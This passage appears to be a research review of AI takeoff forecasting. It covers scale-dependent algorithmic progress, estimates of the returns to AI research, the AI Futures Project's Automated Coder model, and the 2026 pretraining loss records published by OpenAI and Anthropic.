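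Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, based on earlier papers. Forethought cites two later studies that found larger gains, 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but in both it keeps growing with compute. If the studies are right, even less of past progress was independent of scale than Gundlach and colleagues thought.

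Nobody has measured a similar curve for post-training. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably also depends on scale, because a model has to solve some of the problems before training can reinforce its successes.

### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues didn't vary the training data. Loss is a poor measure for comparing datasets, since it depends on which text the model has to predict. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided this problem by scoring models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. These scores are noisier than loss, so Patel and Han repeated some runs.

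Researchers took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes started with GPT-2 and ended with OLMo 2, an open model. The earliest text collection, OpenWebText, had only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, Ultra-FineWeb, draws on broad scrapes of the web and uses a trained classifier to pick the text most likely to improve a model.

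At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better models gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two effects were largely independent, and their sum explained 88% of the variation in scores.

Multiplying them gives a gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is lower than most estimates from released models, but it excludes any gain from using an old idea in a bigger run, because compute stayed fixed throughout. It also excludes post-training and covers only public methods.

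Patel and Han doubt that the split between data and models would be the same for larger models. A small model can't hold much, so every bad page in its training data displaces something useful. A large model has room to spare and may do better with more text of lower quality. Strict filtering can also leave so little text that the model must repeat it dozens of times, which works less well than training on a larger, messier collection. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, concludes that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. The gain from filtering would then shrink as training runs get bigger, unlike the gain from the transformer, which grows.

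The test at 10¹⁹ FLOP probably misses the main benefit of model changes. Patel and Han think that much of the research on models went into making large runs possible, by keeping training stable and getting around limits on memory and bandwidth. A method that prevents a huge run from failing might save no compute in a tiny run that would have succeeded without it.

The experiments didn't test synthetic data, which is text that AI models write for training other models. AI companies use it widely, and Patel and Han see it as a crucial question because there is a limit to how much people can improve a fixed supply of human text.

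### Research on a fixed stock of chips

This matters most for a takeoff driven by software alone, in which AI systems do all the research on AI and the number of chips stays the same. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that the feedback between better software and faster research could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, which would produce a "software intelligence explosion".

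The outcome depends largely on a number called r, the returns to software research. If doubling the total amount of research ever done multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2^r, then an r of 1 means that efficiency doubles too. In the simplest model, the speed of research is proportional to efficiency. Each doubling of total research then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third |
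|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |

Progress keeps speeding up until something else limits it if r is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1. Davidson assumed an r of about 1.25 in his 2023 model.

Forecasters usually estimate r from history, much as Tadepalli did:

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

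In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho argues that the numerator of this fraction is wrong for two reasons. Many estimates of r assume that efficiency grows 3-fold a year, and Ho now thinks 10-fold is closer. Because r is calculated from the logarithm of yearly growth, this change alone would roughly double it. But the same estimates credit researchers with gains that came from scaling up training compute, and those gains would mostly disappear if the stock of chips were fixed.

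Forethought gives a rough idea of the size of the second effect. With training compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the 21,400-fold gain found by Gundlach and colleagues falls to 155-fold. Efficiency then doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7, which would cut r about in half and nearly cancel Ho's first correction. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the invention of the transformer. There was very little progress at that scale afterward, at least from the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues counted.

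Including better data raises the estimate of r. In the experiments by Patel and Han, growth was 1.9-fold a year, a logarithmic rate of 0.63. Dividing this by 0.86, the growth rate of research staff that Tadepalli used, gives a rough estimate for r of about 0.7. Post-training and the companies' unpublished methods would both raise it, and might well bring it above 1.

Ho came to think a software intelligence explosion was less likely, but still possible. Ho left it open partly because AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, an improvement Ho attributed mainly to better data. AI researchers might also find innovations that help a lot at a fixed scale, though Ho suspects these are hard to find because people would otherwise have found them already.

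Forethought argues that scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. If different innovations start to work at different scales, every increase in compute opens up unexplored ideas. If an explosion began when training runs had reached 10³² FLOP, many innovations might be available that don't work at 10²⁷. This is possible, but it mainly means that past values of r are a poor guide in either direction.

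### Davidson's reply

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale dependence makes estimates of r too high, but thinks the error is small. The size of the error depends on how a company measures its progress, which Davidson illustrates with made-up numbers.

One concern is that a new method's measured saving may come mostly from larger training runs. For example, mixture of experts might cut the compute needed for training by a factor of only 1.1 when researchers invent it, but by a factor of 4 when they measure it after training runs have grown a thousandfold. Nearly all of the gain would then depend on extra compute that wouldn't be available in a software intelligence explosion.

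Davidson guesses that companies really compare each new model with their previous recipe. In the second example, also invented, a company trains a model on 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another on 3×10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It can then compare the two recipes at either scale:

| Davidson's made-up figures | At the new scale | At the old scale |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used with the 2026 recipe | 3×10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
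| Compute the 2025 recipe would need to match it | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP |
| Gain | about 3-fold | 2.5-fold |

The old-scale figure is the right one for r, because it leaves out the benefit of the larger run. Since compute only tripled between the two models, the figures aren't far apart. Once an innovation is part of the recipe used for comparison, later growth in its benefit no longer counts as new progress.

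More frequent measurement reduces the error further. Without rounding, the new-scale gain in the example is 3.3-fold, which is a third too high. If the company makes the comparison every three months, compute grows about 1.3-fold each time, and each comparison covers a quarter of the year's innovations. With steady progress, the overstatement for the whole year falls to about 7%.

An error of a third isn't negligible, though. Replacing 3.3-fold with 2.5-fold lowers the growth rate, and therefore r, by about 24%. An r of 2.7 would still be well above the threshold of 1, but an r of 1.07, Tadepalli's central ratio, would drop to about 0.8. The full correction might not apply to Tadepalli's estimate, which relies partly on the cost of running models. The error is small only if r is well above 1 or companies measure often.

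The reply also depends on a guess about what companies do. Estimates of r based on public data, such as the threefold yearly gain from Ho and colleagues, are still open to the objection because they compare models over many years of growing compute.

Even a perfect measurement of past gains doesn't show whether researchers could have discovered scale-dependent innovations without ever-larger experiments. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many software innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A scale-dependent improvement may look bad at small scale but good at large scale, so a researcher with a small budget might discard it.

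Davidson had earlier argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hadn't slowed even though fewer and fewer runs were possible at the largest scale. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use hundreds of advanced GPUs, which is enough to reveal many effects that an outside researcher would miss. Automated researchers could have a harder time, because a huge number of them would have to share the same chips. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson and James Tillman, discusses the problem of small experiment budgets.

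### The missing data

A 2025 forum post, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, says that experts disagree sharply about whether a software intelligence explosion would happen. A company could settle much of the disagreement over scale by training each of its recent recipes at several scales, including the scale of the previous year's model. Companies probably have some of these results already, since they test new recipes on small runs before paying for large ones. Davidson calls on them to publish the data.

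Outside researchers could repeat the comparison of LSTMs and transformers at 10²⁰ FLOP or more. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the power law predicts a gain of about 780-fold, while the exponents from Droppo and Elibol predict about 110-fold, so a single set of runs could rule out one of them. Ho would also like to see measurements of post-training progress and studies of what happens to software progress when researchers have little compute.

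The most useful result for estimating r would be the old-scale gain from each new recipe over several years. If this gain stays close to the new-scale gain, the companies' own figures for algorithmic progress are a fair guide to how much progress they could make on a fixed stock of chips. If it is much smaller, a large part of that progress would stop when compute stopped growing, however many AI researchers were working on it.

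## The AI Futures Project's link from effective compute to task length

A forecaster who knows how fast effective compute will grow still has to estimate what AI can do at each level. Davidson had to guess, using the effective FLOP gap. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters include Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, starts from the time horizon instead. This part of its forecast is based on some data, because METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has measured time horizons on software tasks for models going back to 2019.

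*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach several milestones. One is an Automated Coder, which could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. Another is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would also match the company's best researcher at choosing experiments and learning from them, an ability the modelers call research taste. A third is artificial superintelligence, which would be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

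### From effective compute to research and back

The reference recipe is the training process of the present day, not that of 2020. The model works like this:

1. METR's data give a time horizon for each release date. The modelers simulate how effective compute would have grown with only human researchers, then replace each date with the simulated effective compute.
2. They extend the resulting curve until the time horizon reaches the length they think an Automated Coder needs. The effective compute at that point is the requirement for an Automated Coder.
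3. They draw an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can automate at each level of effective compute. It reaches 100% at the requirement and fits their estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today.
4. A CES production function, like Davidson's but with ρ at −2, adds up the coding work of people and AI.
5. Coding work and the compute available for experiments together determine how many experiments the company can run. Multiplying this by research taste gives research effort.
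6. Research effort raises algorithmic efficiency. Multiplying efficiency by training compute gives a new, higher effective compute, and the loop returns to step 3.

The model therefore uses the time horizon only to set the requirement for an Automated Coder. One of the modelers said they could have set this requirement another way, for example with Cotra's comparisons to biology.

In step 4, the tasks that AI can't yet do limit total output. Even with unlimited AI labor on the automated tasks, automating half of coding multiplies output by at most 2.8, automating 90% by 32, and automating 99% by 1,000. The model then takes roughly the square root of these multipliers, because many programmers working in parallel accomplish less than one programmer working many times faster. This lowers the limits to 1.7, 5.6 and 32, but most of the speedup still comes from automating the last few tasks.

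Research taste also improves with effective compute. The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher, and that each OOM of effective compute moves AI a fixed distance along this scale. Whether better taste alone could keep research accelerating depends on how algorithmic efficiency, S, grows:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

Here R is research effort, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose training compute and the number of experiments stay fixed, so that effective compute grows in proportion to S, and taste grows as effective compute to the power m. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(m−β), so progress accelerates if m is greater than β. (Forethought's condition that r exceed 1 is the special case where m is 1 and r is 1/β.)

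With Lifland's median parameters, improvements in taste alone aren't enough to make each doubling of AI's speedup of research faster than the last, and each takes 20% longer. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. With growing compute and better coding also contributing, 26% of the simulations go from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and 43% within three years.

### Whether each doubling gets easier

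The shape of the curve in step 2 depends on a parameter that the modelers call the doubling difficulty growth factor, or d for short. If one doubling of the time horizon takes a certain number of OOMs of effective compute, the next takes d times as many. When d is 1, every doubling costs the same. When d is below 1, doublings get cheaper, and when it is above 1 they get more expensive. If the first doubling costs g OOMs, then n doublings cost

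g × (1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

or simply g × n when d is 1.

Suppose, with invented starting values, that AI can now complete half-hour tasks and that the next doubling of task length takes half an OOM of effective compute. Twelve doublings would bring task length to about one working year of 2,000 hours, and 19 would bring it to about 130 working years.

| d | To one working year | To 130 working years |
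|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.3 OOMs | 2.5 OOMs |
| 0.9 | 3.6 OOMs | 4.3 OOMs |
| 1 | 6 OOMs | 9.5 OOMs |
| 1.1 | 10.7 OOMs | 25.6 OOMs |

If effective compute grows by one OOM a year, the table also gives the number of years. Whether an Automated Coder needs a time horizon of one year or 130 years hardly matters when d is 0.9, because the horizon becomes infinite after 5 OOMs, but it matters a lot when d is 1. The modelers disagreed by about this much. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, Kokotajlo first thought an Automated Coder would need a horizon of three years, and Lifland thought about 125.

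Setting d to 1 moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures model for this sensitivity, reporting that d alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has 8 parameters, compared with 33.

The choice of d also affects the length of takeoff, mostly by delaying its start. When a commenter changed d from 0.90 to 1.00, the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to more than 4. One of the modelers then tried two separate ways of delaying the Automated Coder to around the start of 2040, setting d to 0.99 in one version and the present doubling time to 9.5 months in the other. In both versions, superintelligence followed four years and two months after the Automated Coder. The modeler guessed that later takeoffs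 are slower mainly because compute is growing more slowly by then in the model.

The modelers think d is probably below 1 because AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. The time horizon must then become infinite at some finite level of effective compute, which can't happen if every doubling of the horizon takes the same increase in effective compute. Another argument for a d below 1 is that extending the horizon from one month to four months may require fewer new skills than extending it from one week to four weeks.

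A commenter agreed that the curve probably bends upward but didn't think this should bring the forecast forward. Suppose forecasters expect an Automated Coder at 10³⁰ FLOP because an exponential curve reaches the required time horizon there, but then learn that the curve is steeper and reaches it at 10²⁸. This might only mean that AI will get good at METR's tasks sooner, while still needing as much effective compute as before to do a company's real coding work. The modelers replied that a very long time horizon is direct evidence that a model is an Automated Coder. That is reasonable if METR's tasks resemble the company's work, but the argument from infinity doesn't show that they do.

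### Coding speed and revenue

The model's parameters changed quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon's present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he assumed an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median forecast for the arrival of an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

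By August, the modelers thought relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", one being that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two other ways to set the requirement. The modelers prefer the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In its simple version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 now, that the doubling time is five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

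This method's result depends more on today's uplift than on the uplift required at the end. Requiring an uplift of 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. Today's uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. The wait would be 44 months if today's uplift is 1.04 and 13 months if it is 4.

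In the full model, one parameter of the S-shaped curve sets whether automation comes gradually or almost "all at once". The modelers now choose its value to match how fast uplift is growing today, then read off where the curve reaches full automation. This replaces a guess about task length with something closer to a measurement. But the method still assumes that the curve is S-shaped, and the modelers can't tell from today's growth whether the curve has a later kink.

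The third method uses the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The results aren't fully independent, since the same people chose the parameters for each method, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift calculation before choosing his.

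The model's website now shows the ECI by default instead of effective compute. The AI Futures Project argues that effective compute has to be defined through some capability measure anyway, and that treating training compute as one number that determines capability seems "increasingly fraught". The two measures are nearly interchangeable in the model because each order of magnitude of effective compute adds a fixed number of ECI points.

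### Smooth and kinked curves

An example with fixed growth in effective compute shows how much the choice of curve matters. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts the recent rate at about one OOM a year. Suppose growth stays at one OOM a year and AI becomes able to do all cognitive tasks in year 4. Going from 20% to 100% of tasks takes four OOMs, or four years, on one curve and half an OOM, or six months, on the other.

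| Year | Increase in effective compute | Share of tasks, smooth curve | Share of tasks, kinked curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 OOMs | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 1 OOM | 40% | 15% |
| 2 | 2 OOMs | 60% | 17% |
| 3 | 3 OOMs | 80% | 19% |
| 3.5 | 3.5 OOMs | 90% | 20% |
| 4 | 4 OOMs | 100% | 100% |

Takeoff lasts four years with the smooth curve and six months with the kinked one. Nobody could tell the two apart from a chart of effective compute, because that column is the same for both. For three and a half years, someone in the kinked world would also have good reason to think that AI was improving slowly. (In reality the column would probably differ, because AI that can do 60% of tasks would speed up research more than AI that can do 17%.)

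A kink could arise if many tasks need the same skill and AI acquires it late, because those tasks would then become possible at about the same time. According to Kokotajlo, two especially plausible candidates are the ability to keep learning on the job (continual learning) and the ability to learn from as few examples as people need. Halstead suggests that AI's judgment and alignment could hold back its coding even if its technical skill keeps improving.

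A single bottleneck task can have a similar effect on output. In the model's coding formula, going from 90% to 99% automation raises the upper limit from 5.6 to 32, far more than automating the first 50% does. Long tasks have their own bottlenecks, because one mistake can ruin the whole task. An AI that gets each step right 97% of the time completes a chain of 100 steps about 5% of the time. That rises to 37% at 99% accuracy per step and 90% at 99.9%.

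Developers might also find a method that gives more capability for the same compute, or that lets them use compute in a new way.

The main argument for smoothness is that the share of tasks AI can do is an average over many tasks. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks and AI learns each one suddenly, at its own level of effective compute. If those levels are spread evenly over four OOMs, AI learns about 250 tasks per OOM, and the total rises smoothly. Averaging doesn't smooth the total if the tasks all depend on the same missing skill, since their levels then bunch together. It also doesn't smooth progress on milestones that require every task, such as the Automated Coder, because AI reaches them only when it learns the hardest task.

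A forecast can be smooth even if the forecaster expects a sudden change. Kokotajlo points out that if the time horizon will jump to infinity at some unknown date, the probability that it has already jumped rises gradually. The model's upward-bending curve can therefore represent uncertainty about when the jump will come, in which case it would be a poor description of the path the time horizon will actually take.

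### The break at reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of math benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite on a particular date, and tested how well each predicted the results of later models, mainly up to six months ahead.

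On the first three measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other upward-bending curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. It also couldn't tell whether more reinforcement learning or longer reasoning caused the faster improvement, because companies started using both at about the same time.

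WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted best. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code for each problem and can't use outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and math, where computers can check answers automatically. Progress may have sped up less on other kinds of work.

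These curves have time on the horizontal axis, so we can't tell from the break whether effective compute grew faster or each OOM of it started to add more capability. If the ECI defines effective compute, as it now more or less does in the AI Futures model, the curve from effective compute to the ECI is straight by construction, so the break has to count as faster growth in effective compute.

The time horizon could still have become more sensitive to effective compute. Kokotajlo doubted this in December 2025, because progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, and nobody expects scores on those to become infinite. He thought companies had been scaling up reinforcement learning from a very low base and would have to slow down once it used most of their training compute. Three months later, new models were still on the faster trend.

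### What equal growth rates would imply

The simplest alternative to a kink or an upward bend is a power law, where every OOM of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues derive one from the growth rates of 2019 to 2025. They assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, and that its growth rate is γ times that of effective compute. They also assume that efficiency comes from experiments, so its growth rate eventually becomes proportional to that of the compute spent on them. If experiments and training each use a constant share of a company's research compute, the growth rate of effective compute is also proportional to that of research compute. The time horizon and research compute had both grown at steady rates, so γ must have been constant, which implies a power law. This corresponds to d = 1 in the AI Futures model.

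The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, which gave a γ of about 0.45, support a power law over about four OOMs, at least within those families. Once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in time horizons, or 95% after a correction for the balance between model size and training data. That balance varied because Meta, for example, trained Llama models of every size on the same text. But the derivation also assumes that time horizons grow at a constant rate, which is harder to defend after the break that Epoch AI found.

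In early 2026, one forecaster noticed that time horizons, effective compute and AI companies' revenue were all growing about tenfold a year, and called this a bit suspicious. The similar rates might mean that time horizons had become more closely tied to effective compute since companies scaled up reinforcement learning. The forecaster leaned toward coincidence, because time horizons had historically grown more slowly than effective compute. Something temporary, such as letting models think for longer, could also have made time horizons grow faster.

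With the slope from Whitfill and colleagues, a γ of 0.45, tenfold growth in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by 2.8, close to the older trend of about 3.3-fold a year. Tenfold growth in the time horizon would need effective compute to grow about 170-fold. So either γ roughly doubled around 2024, which would be a kink, or effective compute as measured by software tasks grew much faster than most estimates. Temporary gains from longer thinking could also explain part of the difference without any change in training.

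### Time on the horizontal axis

Some forecasters would rather leave effective compute out and extend the trend over time. A commenter on the AI Futures model argued that a straight line plotted against time is the better guide unless investment stops or AI starts to speed up research massively. The commenter gave the example of semiconductors, where a 1990 forecast based on the industry's revenue and investment would have been less accurate than one that extended Moore's law. Time fitted the data slightly better than cumulative investment, which fitted better than yearly spending. The comparison stopped in 2010, about when the original trend ended, and the commenter thought investment might have done better after that.

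The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* plotted METR's time horizons against training compute and found a fairly loose fit, with an R² of 0.73. Release dates fit the time horizons better. But the post used physical compute and did not adjust for training recipes, which also improve over time. A commenter added that METR mostly tests leading models, and that the fit with compute would probably be better if the data included well-designed models of many sizes.

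The reply to the semiconductor argument was that if a massive change in investment would break the trend, a moderate change should bend it. Another commenter cited a study of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues (2013), in which cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did. The two predictions were close because production usually grows exponentially, so a trend that is a straight line against time is also a straight line against cumulative production on a log scale.

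As long as effective compute grows at a steady rate, past data can't show whether task length is better forecast from time or from effective compute. The two forecasts diverge once that rate changes. Using OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033, four years later than the 2029 date given by extending the trend over time. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. These delays assume that AI can't make up for scarce compute by doing more of the research itself, so they are probably too long if the AI Futures Project is right about automated research.

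Calendar time seems fine for forecasting a year or two ahead, but it's a poor choice for takeoff, when inputs are expected to stop growing at their usual rates.

### No natural unit for capability

The vertical axis is also a problem because nobody knows of a unit of AI capability that represents the same amount everywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does for warming. Any rule that turns measurements into a capability number can stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others while keeping every model in the same order, so a trend that is straight on one scale may bend sharply on another.

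METR estimated a time horizon of about 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that increase is bigger than all the progress before it, but it is only 1.3 doublings. The ECI rises roughly in a straight line while the time horizon in minutes curves sharply upward, although both cover many of the same models.

The choice of tests can also create a kink, and one critic suggests that this may explain part of the acceleration in 2024. Harder benchmarks from that year onward tend to separate models more sharply, and METR's long tasks probably separate them more sharply than its short ones. Steady progress would then look faster once models reached the harder material. WeirdML, which used the same set of problems throughout, showed no such change. A real acceleration is still possible, but the ECI and the time horizon may share the same distortion.

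The two periods in the example, four years and six months, don't depend on the vertical scale in this way, because each is the time between two events. They do depend on which tasks count and how they are weighted. Weighting tasks by working hours, instead of by earnings as Davidson did, could change the date at which AI reaches 20%, and therefore the length of takeoff, even if the AI stayed the same.

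## What the pretraining records of OpenAI and Anthropic imply

Pretraining loss avoids some of the problems of choosing a scale for capability. It doesn't saturate after a year or two, as many benchmarks do, and researchers have studied its relation to training compute for years. But until late 2026, outsiders could hardly use it for the leading models, because companies kept their figures secret. OpenAI published its record on November 22, 2026, and Anthropic followed on December 4.

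### OpenAI's thirteen models

OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". It does the same for every token in the test text, and the log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A log-perplexity of 0.69 therefore means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of one half.

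overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's main figures. The last column converts them into probabilities:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

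In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict a huge collection of data. If so, the best way to follow progress is to measure how well models predict.

The test text is a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own codebase, which the company keeps out of its training data. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, OpenAI uses private code because models trained on most of the internet have often seen benchmark questions or near copies of them, so a better score may only show better memory.

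In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, 2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of the 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, leaving out a newer internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The ratio could be from four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to a Swedish news report, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

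The slow period was an early drop followed by a long flat stretch. GPT-4 was already 0.08 below GPT-3.5, a drop that would take more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. The "old trend" is the average of the drop and the flat stretch, so it's not obvious that anyone should have expected it to continue.

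### Anthropic's curve

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's record runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. Each company uses its own test data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

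Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also says that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is well below the trend for the largest runs. The largest known training run in mid-2022 used about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, and growth of 3.6-fold a year would have brought the largest runs to about 5×10²⁶ by mid-2026. Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities.

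He adds that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have typically been too high. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency based on released models are then too low, because overestimating a model's compute threefold means underestimating its efficiency threefold. An error of the same factor for every model doesn't affect the estimated yearly growth in efficiency, but if the error has grown over time, efficiency has improved faster than those estimates suggest.

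### Converting loss into effective compute

To convert a loss into effective compute, one needs the scaling curve of a reference recipe. The usual form is

L = L₀ + k·C^(−a)

As before, L₀ is the floor, the loss that no amount of training can remove. (Even a perfect predictor can't know what name a programmer will give to a new variable.) Solving for compute at two different losses and dividing gives

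E₂/E₁ = ((L₁ − L₀)/(L₂ − L₀))^(1/a)

The constant k cancels, so the answer depends only on the floor and the exponent a, and it is very sensitive to both. The values below are illustrative, not estimates for OpenAI's models.

If loss can reach zero, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the ratio inside the brackets 0.91/0.76, or about 1.2. With an exponent of 0.05, raising that ratio to the power 1/0.05 = 20 gives a 37-fold increase in effective compute. If loss cannot go below 0.5, the removable loss falls from 0.41 to 0.26, a ratio of about 1.58, and the same calculation gives an increase of about 9,000-fold. With an exponent of 0.1, the two increases would be 6-fold and 95-fold.

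A real fit would estimate the floor and the exponent together, which removes some of this fragility. Suppose OpenAI had trained one recipe at two sizes, and a tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss from 0.99 to 0.91. (This is invented. The real figures of 0.99 and 0.91 belong to different recipes.) A higher floor then requires a larger exponent to match the two runs, and the two changes partly cancel:

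| Assumed floor | Increase with the exponent fixed at 0.05 | Exponent that matches the two runs | Increase with that exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37-fold | 0.037 | 140-fold |
| 0.3 | 280-fold | 0.054 | 200-fold |
| 0.5 | 9,000-fold | 0.077 | 360-fold |
| 0.6 | 560,000-fold | 0.100 | 760-fold |

The answers in the second column differ by a factor of 15,000, and those in the last by a factor of less than 6. We would therefore learn more from one pair of runs than from arguing about the floor. Some uncertainty would remain, because the answers in the last column still rise steeply as the floor approaches 0.76. OpenAI expects to reach at least 0.70, so it presumably thinks the floor is lower than that.

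The same conversion applies to METR's two rates. With an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, a year's fall from 0.91 at the old rate corresponds to a 1.6-fold increase in effective compute, and a year's fall at the new rate corresponds to a 43-fold increase. With a floor of 0.5, the increases are 3-fold and 14,000-fold.

All but the 14,000 are at least conceivable, but the low ones are odd. By Epoch AI's figures, the physical compute used in the industry's largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year. Unless the exponent is well below 0.05 or the floor well above 0.5, the effective compute of OpenAI's base models grew more slowly than that. If so, either OpenAI's recipes were getting worse, which is hard to believe, or the company had mostly stopped making its pretraining runs bigger.

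### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

Steady growth in effective compute can't produce the break. If effective compute rises by the same factor every year, the removable part of the loss shrinks by the same percentage each year, so the yearly falls get smaller. A sevenfold speedup means either that effective compute grew much faster or that the measurement is wrong.

Better algorithms are the simplest explanation, and Kaplan's remarks about Claude suggest that training recipes can improve a lot without record amounts of compute. But OpenAI published losses by date, without the compute used to reach them. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that information, a 37-fold gain in effective compute could come from a recipe 37 times as efficient, from 37 times as much compute, or from a combination of the two.

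**Delayed scaling and a backlog of research** arriving together could also explain the break in METR's fit. The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR for omitting it. gw writes that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, at almost the same date as the break, the company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied all the ideas it had accumulated, and then used its spare computing capacity for several larger runs in a row. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for another very large run of three or four months.

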